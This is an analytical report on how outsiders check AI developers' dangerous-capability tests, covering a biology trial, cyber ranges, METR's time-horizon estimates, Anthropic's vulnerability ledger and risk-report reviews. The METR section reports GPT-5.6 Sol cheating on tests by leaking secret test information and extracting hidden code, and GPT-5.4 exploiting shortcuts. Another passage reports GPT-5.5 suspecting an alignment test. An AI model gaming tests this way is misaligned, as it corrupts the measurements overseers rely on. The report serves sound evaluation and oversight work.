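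The trial is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people in the internet group finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. At the top of the confidence interval, models would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase that anyone responsible for a capability threshold would want to know about.

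The participants may also have got less help than the models could have given. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, although the work includes judging the health of cells by eye. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, and beginners could not easily spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture, so more practice with chatbots might not have changed the result much.

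The trial also gives good reason not to rely on participants' beliefs about uplift. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced of their value. Developers often report such beliefs from exercises in which, unlike in the trial, everyone has a model. In one for Claude Mythos 5.2 that thezvi quotes, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished a task in the time without the model, a claim that may be true but that nobody tested.

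Hong and colleagues published the trial six months after it ended, and participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Developers have since released much stronger models, including Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The trial is therefore useful as a baseline and a design to repeat, but it cannot show that current models are safe. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

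### Designing RNA without knowing what it does

A computer-based task takes hours instead of weeks, so testers can repeat it for each new model. Anthropic uses one from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, as evidence about CB-2. The model gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an experiment, but is not told what the experiment measured. It must predict the numbers for other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible.

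The prediction score is the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the true values. The design score is the true value of the best new sequence. Because the data are unpublished, the model cannot have memorised the answers. Reviewers do not have to judge the model's reasoning, but they would want to know how Dyno gets the true value of a new sequence. The September card for Mythos 5.1 does not specify whether it comes from a laboratory measurement or a computer simulation.

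Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people with leading skills in machine learning and biology. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model's average score beats three-quarters of them, and sets a second benchmark at the best person's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both scores and did better than 90% of the people on prediction.

One of the model's eight attempts also beat the best person's prediction score, but this could be chance. If the eight attempts and the 57 people were equally good on average and equally varied, one of the attempts would get the highest score about 12% of the time (8 out of 65). The averages are better evidence, and they support Anthropic's view that the model performs about as well as top specialists on this task.

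MCNAIR, the group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, questioned whether the comparison was fair to the model. The people were told to spend at most two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. MCNAIR estimated that the tokens cost $50, that a suitable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour, and that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. At those rates, two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750, so the gap could be even wider.

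However, the two budgets are nearly the same when measured in hours. Which measure is right depends on what the test is for. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between comparing systems under the same conditions and finding the best a model can do. A fixed two-hour limit is reasonable for a comparison with people. But an attacker would not stop after $50 of computing, so a decision about CB-2 requires knowing the model's best performance. MCNAIR was therefore right to ask for results at several budgets.

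Anthropic ran a version with two million tokens and 24 hours of tool use, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But Anthropic also gave the model eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, with their scores, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the extra tokens and time. Anthropic does not compare these results with the human scores, because the human participants had no such reports.

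The dispute matters more for estimating how far the model might exceed human specialists than for the CB-2 verdict. Anthropic calls success at this task "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences, and it based its verdict mainly on red-teaming. It reached the same verdict later in September for Claude Opus 5.5, which it says differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests.

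### Simulated networks

Computer security suits this approach better, because a test can include much of the real work without harming anyone. Testers build a network of simulated machines, called a cyber range, and the model has to get from a starting point to a protected target. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses such ranges. A program can check whether the model reached the target, so the institute can run many attempts without having an expert grade each one.

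A reviewer without access to the attack code could learn a lot from the number of stages in the network, the share of attempts that reached each stage and the token budget for each attempt. The budget is especially important. OpenAI reports that when the institute raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A score at 10 million tokens would therefore have understated the danger, even if it recorded the outcome accurately.

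The software around the model also affects the score. On OpenAI's own ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when the software kept a condensed record of its earlier work during long attempts. OpenAI therefore recommends that testers describe a score as a lower bound if more effort would still improve it, and that they report the expected cost of each success. For example, if an attempt costs $200 and one in 20 succeeds, the expected cost is $4,000. Many criminals could afford that price, even with a success rate of only 5%, if they could keep trying unnoticed.

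### When the proxy leaves out the hard part

An instrument can show that someone completed the proxy task, but not that the proxy resembles the harmful task. Lysozyme, for example, survives careless handling that would ruin many other proteins. A student who purifies it has learned to separate proteins, but may still be unable to purify a fragile one. If the harmful task depended on a fragile protein, the lysozyme test would leave out what makes that task difficult.

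A proxy test that leaves out one hard step can greatly exaggerate the danger. Suppose a harmful task has five steps, and a beginner with a model has an 80% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 2% chance of completing the last. The beginner would complete a proxy made up of the first four steps about 41% of the time, but the whole task only about 0.8% of the time.

Omitting the last step can also hide danger. If beginners without the model have a 60% chance at each of the first four steps, about 13% will pass the proxy, and the model appears to make success about three times as likely. This ratio holds for the whole task if the model does not help with the last step. But if the model raises the chance of completing that step from 0.2% to 2%, it makes success at the whole task more than 30 times as likely, and the proxy does not detect most of that increase.

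A test meant to show safety also has to meet the condition from Barnett and Thiergart that nobody could do the harm without the skills the proxy measures. The condition fails if an attacker can take another route. For example, someone who can buy lysozyme from a supplier does not need to purify it, so they could fail the purification test and still get the enzyme.

It is not obvious whether the completion rates in the laboratory trial are too high or too low. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real project would be by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the cloning task, and not asking anyone to join the steps into one project. But participants could not study between sessions or ask another person for help, which a real attacker could do.

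Experts may also be wrong about which step is hard. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which has a reputation for being difficult to learn without a teacher. Cloning and virus production were much harder than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. Testers who had included only cell culture, because they thought it was the main obstacle, would have misjudged what beginners can do.

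Some automated biology tests involve no biological experiments. In the DNA-screening test that Anthropic intends to drop, Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but it got full marks on the criterion for evading screening. Nobody makes the designs, so a high score cannot show that any of them would work.

Cyber ranges can have similar gaps. A range where nobody watches for intruders tests whether a model can get in, but not whether it can avoid being caught, which may be harder in a well-defended company. A range with unusually strong defences could instead understate what the model can do against typical targets.

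Checking how well a harmless proxy represents a dangerous task requires an expert who knows the dangerous task, and a list of that task's hardest steps may be hazardous. A restricted-view reviewer can confirm that participants completed the proxy, but must rely on someone with clearance to judge how well it represents the dangerous task. Cleared experts could help by separately comparing the two tasks and publishing a short verdict. The verdict should not name any missing stage, but it could say, for example, that "the proxy covers most stages but omits one that we consider difficult".

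### When the model takes a shortcut

A result can also be genuine even though the model did not do the intended work. In the lysozyme test, a student might buy a tube of the enzyme and hand it in, and the instrument would measure excellent purity. In a cyber range, the testers might leave a copy of the secret marker in a file the model can open, and the model would return the right string without breaking into the protected machine.

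OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some software tasks when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

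METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software, and it calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

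The estimates differ so much because they depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the testers discard those five tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

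Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

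METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested its abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. This judgement is reasonable, but some of the scores came from OpenAI, whose model was under review. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

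A similar problem arose when METR tested GPT-5.4. The first estimate was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, it fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of its successful attempts. A program had checked every result, but people had to examine the attempts to tell which ones reflected the intended skill.

In a security test, a shortcut may be evidence of the ability that worries the testers. A model that breaks into the scoring program has not completed the simulated attack, but it has shown that it can break into a program. Finding a copy of the marker left in an open file is weaker evidence, because it takes little skill and a real company might not make the same mistake. The testers should decide whether an attacker could use a similar shortcut outside the test, and report that separately from the main score.

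Someone also has to read what a model wrote when it fails a test, because it may have refused the task, run into a broken tool or deliberately done badly. Reading can matter even when the model succeeds. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo, another outside evaluator, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might stop its release or cause developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. Only its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). These signs were at least moderate in 52% of these cases, compared with none of the comparison cases.

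Many people can examine the full record of a harmless software task, but the record of a hazardous one may contain operational detail, so its reader needs clearance. Outcome checks save that reader a great deal of work, because they can concentrate on the successes and a random sample of the failures. They could then publish the number of suspected shortcuts, a general reason for each decision and the score under each rule. A second cleared reader should independently classify some of the same attempts, since the boundary between cheating and an unexpected solution is not always obvious. METR gives no figure for how often its reviewers agreed about GPT-5.6 Sol, although its estimate depends heavily on their decisions.

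## Outside checks on software flaws found by AI

AI models can find flaws in software that people use every day and in simulated networks. Until a software flaw is fixed, an attacker could use a description of it to break into computers that run the software. Anthropic's programme for reporting these flaws is the largest known case of outsiders checking sensitive results from an AI model one at a time. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these results.

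The programme began as evidence for a claim about dangerous capabilities. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic could describe very few of them. This secrecy is temporary because Anthropic can publish the details once users have installed a fix, and anyone can then check the earlier verdict. A workable plan for a biological weapon, by contrast, stays dangerous.

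### One flaw from discovery to publication

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) is the public record of a memory error in c-blosc2, an open-source data compression library. Mythos Preview found the error by reading the code without running it, and rated it high, the second-highest of four severity levels. Trail of Bits, a security firm, judged the flaw real and also rated it high. The firm reported it to the library's maintainers on 27 March 2026, and a fix came out the same day. The maintainers gave no rating of their own. Anthropic published the record on 17 August.

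In the usual process, according to Carlini and colleagues, one copy of the model searches the software and writes a report, and another copy checks whether the flaw is real and important. Anthropic then passes the most serious candidates to outside reviewers. Anthropic (2026) explains on its disclosure dashboard that each finding in this process goes to one of six firms. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers.

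The firms and the maintainers both assess the findings with access to the full details, while everyone else sees only limited information until publication. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes what the public learns at each stage.

| Stage | Who can read the details | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report to the maintainers | Anthropic and, if it reviews the finding, a security firm | A digital fingerprint of the finding and a date, if Anthropic plans to report it |
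| After the report | The maintainers as well | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure period | Anyone | Also the project, the type of flaw and usually Anthropic's analysis |

Even the published record of the c-blosc2 flaw contains little about Trail of Bits' review. It gives the firm's verdict ("true positive") and rating, but not its reasons. It also includes Anthropic's original note that nobody had yet reproduced the flaw by running the software. Trail of Bits may well have done so later, since reproducing flaws is part of the reviewing firms' job, but the record doesn't show whether it did.

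Publication can also be slow. Under the policy that applied to this flaw, Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users had time to install the fix. The c-blosc2 record appeared after 143 days. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten findings that had passed the policy's 90-day deadline without publication. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens that deadline for flaws the company reports from January 2027, to 30 days for those rated critical or high and 45 days for the rest. The policy still allows exceptions.

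### How the numbers grew

The first figures covered only 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that the outside reviewers had given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and had been within one level of the model's rating in 98%. They did not say how many reports the reviewers had rejected as false. Anthropic has published fuller counts since May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
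|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, reported without a firm's review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixed after the report | 97 | 629 |

If the verdicts from May have not changed, the firms have since reviewed another 4,476 findings and confirmed 95.7% of them. But the model finds candidates faster than people can check them, and the number of candidates that no outside firm had reviewed rose from 21,119 to 31,590 over the same period. At the average pace since May, the firms would need more than three years to clear this backlog, even if the model stopped searching.

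Most reports now reach maintainers without a firm's review. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors checked every report by hand before Anthropic sent it. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had sent 1,129 unvetted reports because maintainers had asked for them. By November, such reports made up 63% of the total, and Anthropic no longer gave the maintainers' requests as the only reason for sending them. It warns that unvetted reports may describe flaws that do not exist.

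Anthropic also lowered three of its totals in November, including the number of flaws it had reported, because many of the reports duplicated its other findings. Duplicates still count as real in the confirmation rate, so the 6,009 confirmed findings may represent fewer separate flaws.

### What a 94% confirmation rate measures

The security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised the main objection to the April figures within days. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they called the agreement on severity impressive but incomplete, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. They noted that other researchers had found that similar models can detect nearly every real flaw and still report convincing but imaginary ones in code that developers have already fixed. They wanted the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered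 output.

The later figures answer part of this objection. By May, the firms had rejected 174 of the 1,900 findings they had reviewed. By November, they had rejected 367 of 6,376, or 5.8%. If the model mostly produced false alarms, the rejection rate could be this low only if its output had been filtered very well. The output was filtered, however, since the second copy of the model discards some reports and Anthropic chooses which of the rest to send out.

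Echo, a company that sells software security, made the same point after analysing the May figures. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo thought the 1,900 reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so their confirmation rate might describe only the best candidates. Anthropic's own numbers support this doubt. By May, people had reviewed 1,752 (28%) of the 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical, but only about 1% of the 16,817 with lower ratings.

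The rate for all candidates could therefore be very different. The overall rate in November would be 57% if half of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates were real, and 16% if none were. The second case is very unlikely, since many candidates are memory errors, which an automatic tool can detect when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues note that all 112 findings from an earlier model that Anthropic sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were real. The model's accuracy is harder to predict for flaws that no tool can confirm, such as a mistake in the rules about who may open a file.

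A small random sample would narrow this range considerably. Suppose Anthropic picked 300 unreviewed candidates at random and the firms confirmed 240 of them. The confirmation rate for all unreviewed candidates would then probably be between 75% and 85%. The firms reviewed about 27 findings a day between May and November, so reviewing 300 would take them less than two weeks. Measuring how many flaws the model misses would need a different test, in which the testers already know where the flaws are.

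The reviewers are also not fully independent. Anthropic chose and hired the six firms, and a firm that wants more work has some reason not to disappoint its client. But the firms often report the flaws to maintainers themselves, and sending false reports would damage their reputation. The simplest check would be to send some findings to two firms without telling either what the other had decided. Anthropic normally sends each finding to only one firm, so its figures don't measure how often two firms would agree.

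The count of "confirmed" flaws also includes real flaws that the maintainers already knew about and flaws they are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code rarely runs. Including these is reasonable for testing whether the model can recognise faulty code, but it overstates the number of useful discoveries. Anthropic calls the confirmed count only one proxy for impact and considers the number of fixes more reliable, though slower to appear.

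Maintainers know the software best, so they are better placed than the firms to judge whether a flaw matters, and most have no contract with Anthropic. The dashboard shows that they had acknowledged 3,635 reports by November, but an acknowledgement means only that they replied. If Anthropic published how many reports the maintainers had rejected, outsiders could compare the firms' verdicts with the maintainers'.

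### Three ratings of the same flaw

Firms and maintainers can agree that a flaw is real but disagree about how serious it is. The November dashboard compares the model's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
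| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The model's and the firms' ratings match exactly in 88.0% of cases and are within one level in 97.9%, almost the same as in April. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.78. Most of the agreement comes from the many findings that both rated high. The firms confirmed 170 of the model's 302 critical ratings, or 56%. Where they disagreed, the firms chose a lower rating about three times as often as a higher one (169 cases against 56).

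The agreement may also be partly due to the procedure. The model's rating is already on the report before any outside review, and Anthropic does not say whether the firms see it. A reviewer who sees a report already marked "high" may need a strong reason to choose a different rating. Hiding the model's rating until the firm had recorded its own would remove this influence.

Selection has probably raised the figure too. The comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to high and critical ones. If a firm lowers a rating from high to medium, Anthropic has less reason to report the finding soon, so the disagreement may never enter the comparison. Suppose the model rates 100 real flaws as high, and the firms agree on 60 and lower the other 40 to medium. If Anthropic reports all 60 but only five of the 40, the published agreement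 is 92% (60 of 65), although the firms agreed with the model on only 60% of the flaws.

The May figures, which do not have this limit, support the same conclusion. Of the 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. Those 1,094 were 69% of the real flaws, against 96% in the November comparison. The model may have become better at rating flaws, but the different selection seems more likely to explain most of the gap. The May figures also came mainly from the outside firms, although Anthropic reviewed a few of the findings itself.

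Anthropic estimated how many serious flaws the model had found by applying the lower figure, the 62.4% confirmation rate (1,094 of 1,752), to all 6,202 candidates rated high or critical. It expected nearly 3,900 to be confirmed. This is much better than counting all 6,202, but it assumes that reviewers would confirm the remaining candidates at the same rate.

Maintainers agree with the model less often than the firms do. Echo compared the model's ratings for 27 published flaws with ratings from the maintainers and from independent scoring under CVSS, a standard system for rating severity. The ratings differed for 14 of the 27, and the model's was too high in 13 of those. The outside ratings matched only one of its eight critical ratings. The sample is small and mixes two kinds of outside rating, but an outside tester, the security company XBOW (2026), also found that Mythos Preview tended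 to overstate the practical relevance of its findings, although the model was very good at examining source code.

Individual records show where the ratings diverge, although many lack one of the three.

| Software | Claude | Security firm | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-blosc2 | High | High | None |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | High | High | Medium |
| MinIO, a data storage system | Critical | High | Medium |
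| gitoxide, a tool for managing code | High | None | High |

The wolfSSL ratings come from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), and the gitoxide ratings from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-6SNS6KMP · gitoxidelabs/gitoxide* (2026). Help Net Security describes the MinIO case and a larger disagreement about Temporal, a system for running automated tasks. The model rated a flaw in Temporal as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A condition like this depends on how people set up the software, so someone who reads only the source code can easily miss it.

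Anthropic generally defers to the maintainers when the two disagree about a flaw's severity. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to fix it, though maintainers may have an interest in making their software look safe. Garrity complained in June that Anthropic's ledger, its public list of findings, gave severity ratings without the factors behind them. Each rating is still a single word, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a disagreement is about the code or about how people use it.

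### How a hash commitment works

The fingerprints in Anthropic's ledger are hash commitments. A biochemist who sets her students a puzzle could use one to prove on Friday that she had settled on an answer by Monday.

1. She writes "The enzyme is in the liquid that ran through the column" and adds a long string of random characters.
2. She puts the whole text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a string of fixed length. Anthropic's ledger uses one called SHA-3-512, which produces 128 characters.
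3. On Monday she publishes this string, called the hash, and keeps the text to herself.
4. On Friday she publishes the text, including the random characters. The students put it through the same function and check that they get Monday's hash.

If she had changed even a comma after Monday, the students would get a different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash, so she cannot swap in another answer.

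There is also no practical way to work backwards from a hash to the text. A student can only guess a text, calculate its hash and compare it with the biochemist's. Guessing would be easy if the biochemist had left out the random characters, because the puzzle has few plausible answers. With 32 random characters of the kind that testers hide in a cyber range, a computer that tried a trillion texts a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

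The hashed text for the c-blosc2 flaw contains no separate random string. But anyone trying to guess it would have had to match Anthropic's exact wording, an eight-character identifier and a creation time down to the second, so the text was still well hidden.

A hash commitment proves that a text existed in its current form when its hash was published, but not that the text is true. The biochemist could commit to a wrong answer, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Showing that a hidden flaw is real requires either a reviewer who can read the details or a more elaborate cryptographic proof.

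### What Anthropic's ledger adds

By November, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Each has a "date committed", but Anthropic warns that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it calculated or published the hash, so outsiders can rely only on a date that someone else recorded. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a public security mailing list, preserved May's total of 1,596 reported flaws in a copy that Anthropic cannot edit. Copies of the hashes saved by outsiders would establish their dates in the same way.

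Even if the dates are accurate, some of the hashes are dated too late to show that the model found the flaws first. Anthropic dates its hash for the c-blosc2 flaw to 9 April, 13 days after the fix, and its hash for the gitoxide flaw to 8 May, two weeks after the fix. By then, anyone could have studied the corrected code and written a description of the flaw. Garrity also noticed several flaws that were fixed before Anthropic reported them, which could mean that somebody else had already discovered them.

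The ledger could also mislead if Anthropic committed to many doubtful findings and revealed only the good ones. Its rules partly prevent this. Anthropic can withdraw an entry, for example because the finding was wrong, duplicated a known flaw or needed an edit, but it promises never to remove the hash, so readers can count the withdrawals. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before publication, readers see only the hash and the date, and cannot tell a false alarm from a corrected typing error. Publishing the number of withdrawals for each reason would solve most of this problem without revealing any flaw.

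The hashes are more useful for protecting the ratings. The hidden text includes the severity ratings that the model and the firm had given by the time Anthropic calculated the hash. If the firm later changes its rating, the public record shows the new one beside the original. Testers could similarly protect experts' scores for biological plans by publishing a hash of each expert's score sheet before the experts compare results. A cleared auditor could later check that nobody had changed the original scores to make the panel appear to agree.

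## Outside reviews of a developer's risk report

A developer has to draw a conclusion about risk from its test results, and an outsider can check that reasoning without reading or grading any answers. Suppose a laboratory claims that an AI model cannot help students purify lysozyme, because ten students tried it and all failed. A reviewer can ask whether ten students are enough, whether they had the best version of the model, and what counted as failure. The reviewer may decide that the evidence does not prove the claim, even if the claim is true.

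An outside review of a risk report needs little operational detail, because much of the argument is about samples, comparisons and assumptions. But the reviewer starts from facts the developer supplied, and can test them only as far as the developer gives access. Some reviewers have seen unpublished evidence, others have examined only the developer's methods, and some have had only the public record.

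### METR's review of a report on automated research

The most detailed example is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In that section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, but a reviewer could examine those in much the same way.

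Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR also drew on material from its review of an earlier Anthropic report, including five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions.

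Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out the ability in question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met the threshold.

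METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it, and the result would have looked like unanimous reassurance. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

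The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its opening lines told employees that it would help rule the threshold in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that employees can judge AI's effect on their work accurately, because programmers in its own trials had found this difficult. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners gives this doubt some support, because the participants' beliefs about the models' help were a poor guide to their results.

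Anthropic contacted the five employees who did not choose the lowest answer at first. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 employees had misread the question in a way that made the model look weaker. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

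METR also questioned the argument itself, noting that AI could speed up research dramatically before automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic had assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR considered this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it, and said it lacked the expertise to investigate the claim for weapons or cybersecurity.

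METR rated five of Anthropic's claims. These are the ratings from the updated version of its review.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information provided | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
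| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field. Without this evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have classed some of the issues as critical.

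This is a reasonable way to reach a verdict, but it would not work before a release, when the model has not yet had months of public use. The same report might have received a much less favorable review at that stage. METR's review also took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. By then Anthropic had already offered some partners the more capable Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

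### Why there are two versions of the review

METR wrote one version of its review about the risk report as it stood on 27 April and another about the report as it expected Anthropic to revise it. In the original version, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five employees had never directly answered the key question, so it was wrong to say that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. The other 15 had put the chance that it did below 50%, some only after the follow-up.

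The updated version leaves out this objection because METR expected Anthropic to correct the mistake. It also drops a smaller complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements in the question. As a result, METR found a significant problem with the presentation of the evidence in the original version and none in the updated one. METR advises people to read the original. Publishing both was a good decision, because the updated version alone would have made the report look accurate from the start.

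METR also disclosed that Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the process was a pilot, could veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to remove the general veto in future.

A veto can mislead the public even if developers seldom use it. Suppose six of ten reviews are favourable and four are critical, and developers block three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, only one of them critical. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have known if the review had been withheld.

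### Reviewing the chemical and biological sections

A reviewer of the weapons sections has to know whether the tests cover the difficult parts of making a weapon. SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, has published a report on a recent Anthropic risk report. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, cites SecureBio's report as a description of the minimum an outside assessor should do. The assessor would see all the non-public data behind a decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions about the risk.

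With that access, a specialist could learn what Anthropic's system cards don't explain, such as why one chemist gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 for uplift. But Anthropic would still have chosen the graders and set the tasks.

Even a specialist who sees all the evidence behind a decision can miss a danger that the developer has not noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

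Anthropic published its February risk report while this gap was open, and did not treat the platforms as a source of risk. In August it raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low. A reviewer who checked only whether the February conclusion followed from the stated facts would have had no reason to object. Reviewers could more usefully have asked who could reach the models without passing through the filters, and how Anthropic knew its list was complete.

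### Reviewing only the method

Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. One example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could train the model to reach the "High" level for biology or cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI tried the harmful training itself, a process called adversarial fine-tuning.

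Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and skill to run these tests, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. Over several weeks, it gave them records of the model's attempts and details of the training, and collected their recommendations in a structured form. It then changed the final training process in response. Its research paper and the model's system card list the recommendations it adopted and give its reasons for rejecting the others.

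This record is more useful than a statement that experts approved the method, because outsiders can use it to judge whether OpenAI had good reasons to reject a recommendation. The assessors also gave their advice early enough to improve the test, whereas METR could only criticise a survey that Anthropic had already finished.

The review is weaker because the assessors did not carry out the training themselves. They can recommend a stronger training method but may still not know how well the developer applied it.

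### Working from the public record

MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without special access. It agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but made three criticisms.

The outside reviewer thought the decision depended too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemical weapons. It suspected that Anthropic had given the model too small a budget in the RNA design task. It was also very concerned that Anthropic had apparently not asked any third party to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities or verify the company's claims about CB-2.

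The complaint about third parties is the most persuasive. Anthropic had given outside groups a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously. Biological tests need stricter precautions, but SecureBio has run them on several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could at least have shown the score sheets to an outside specialist.

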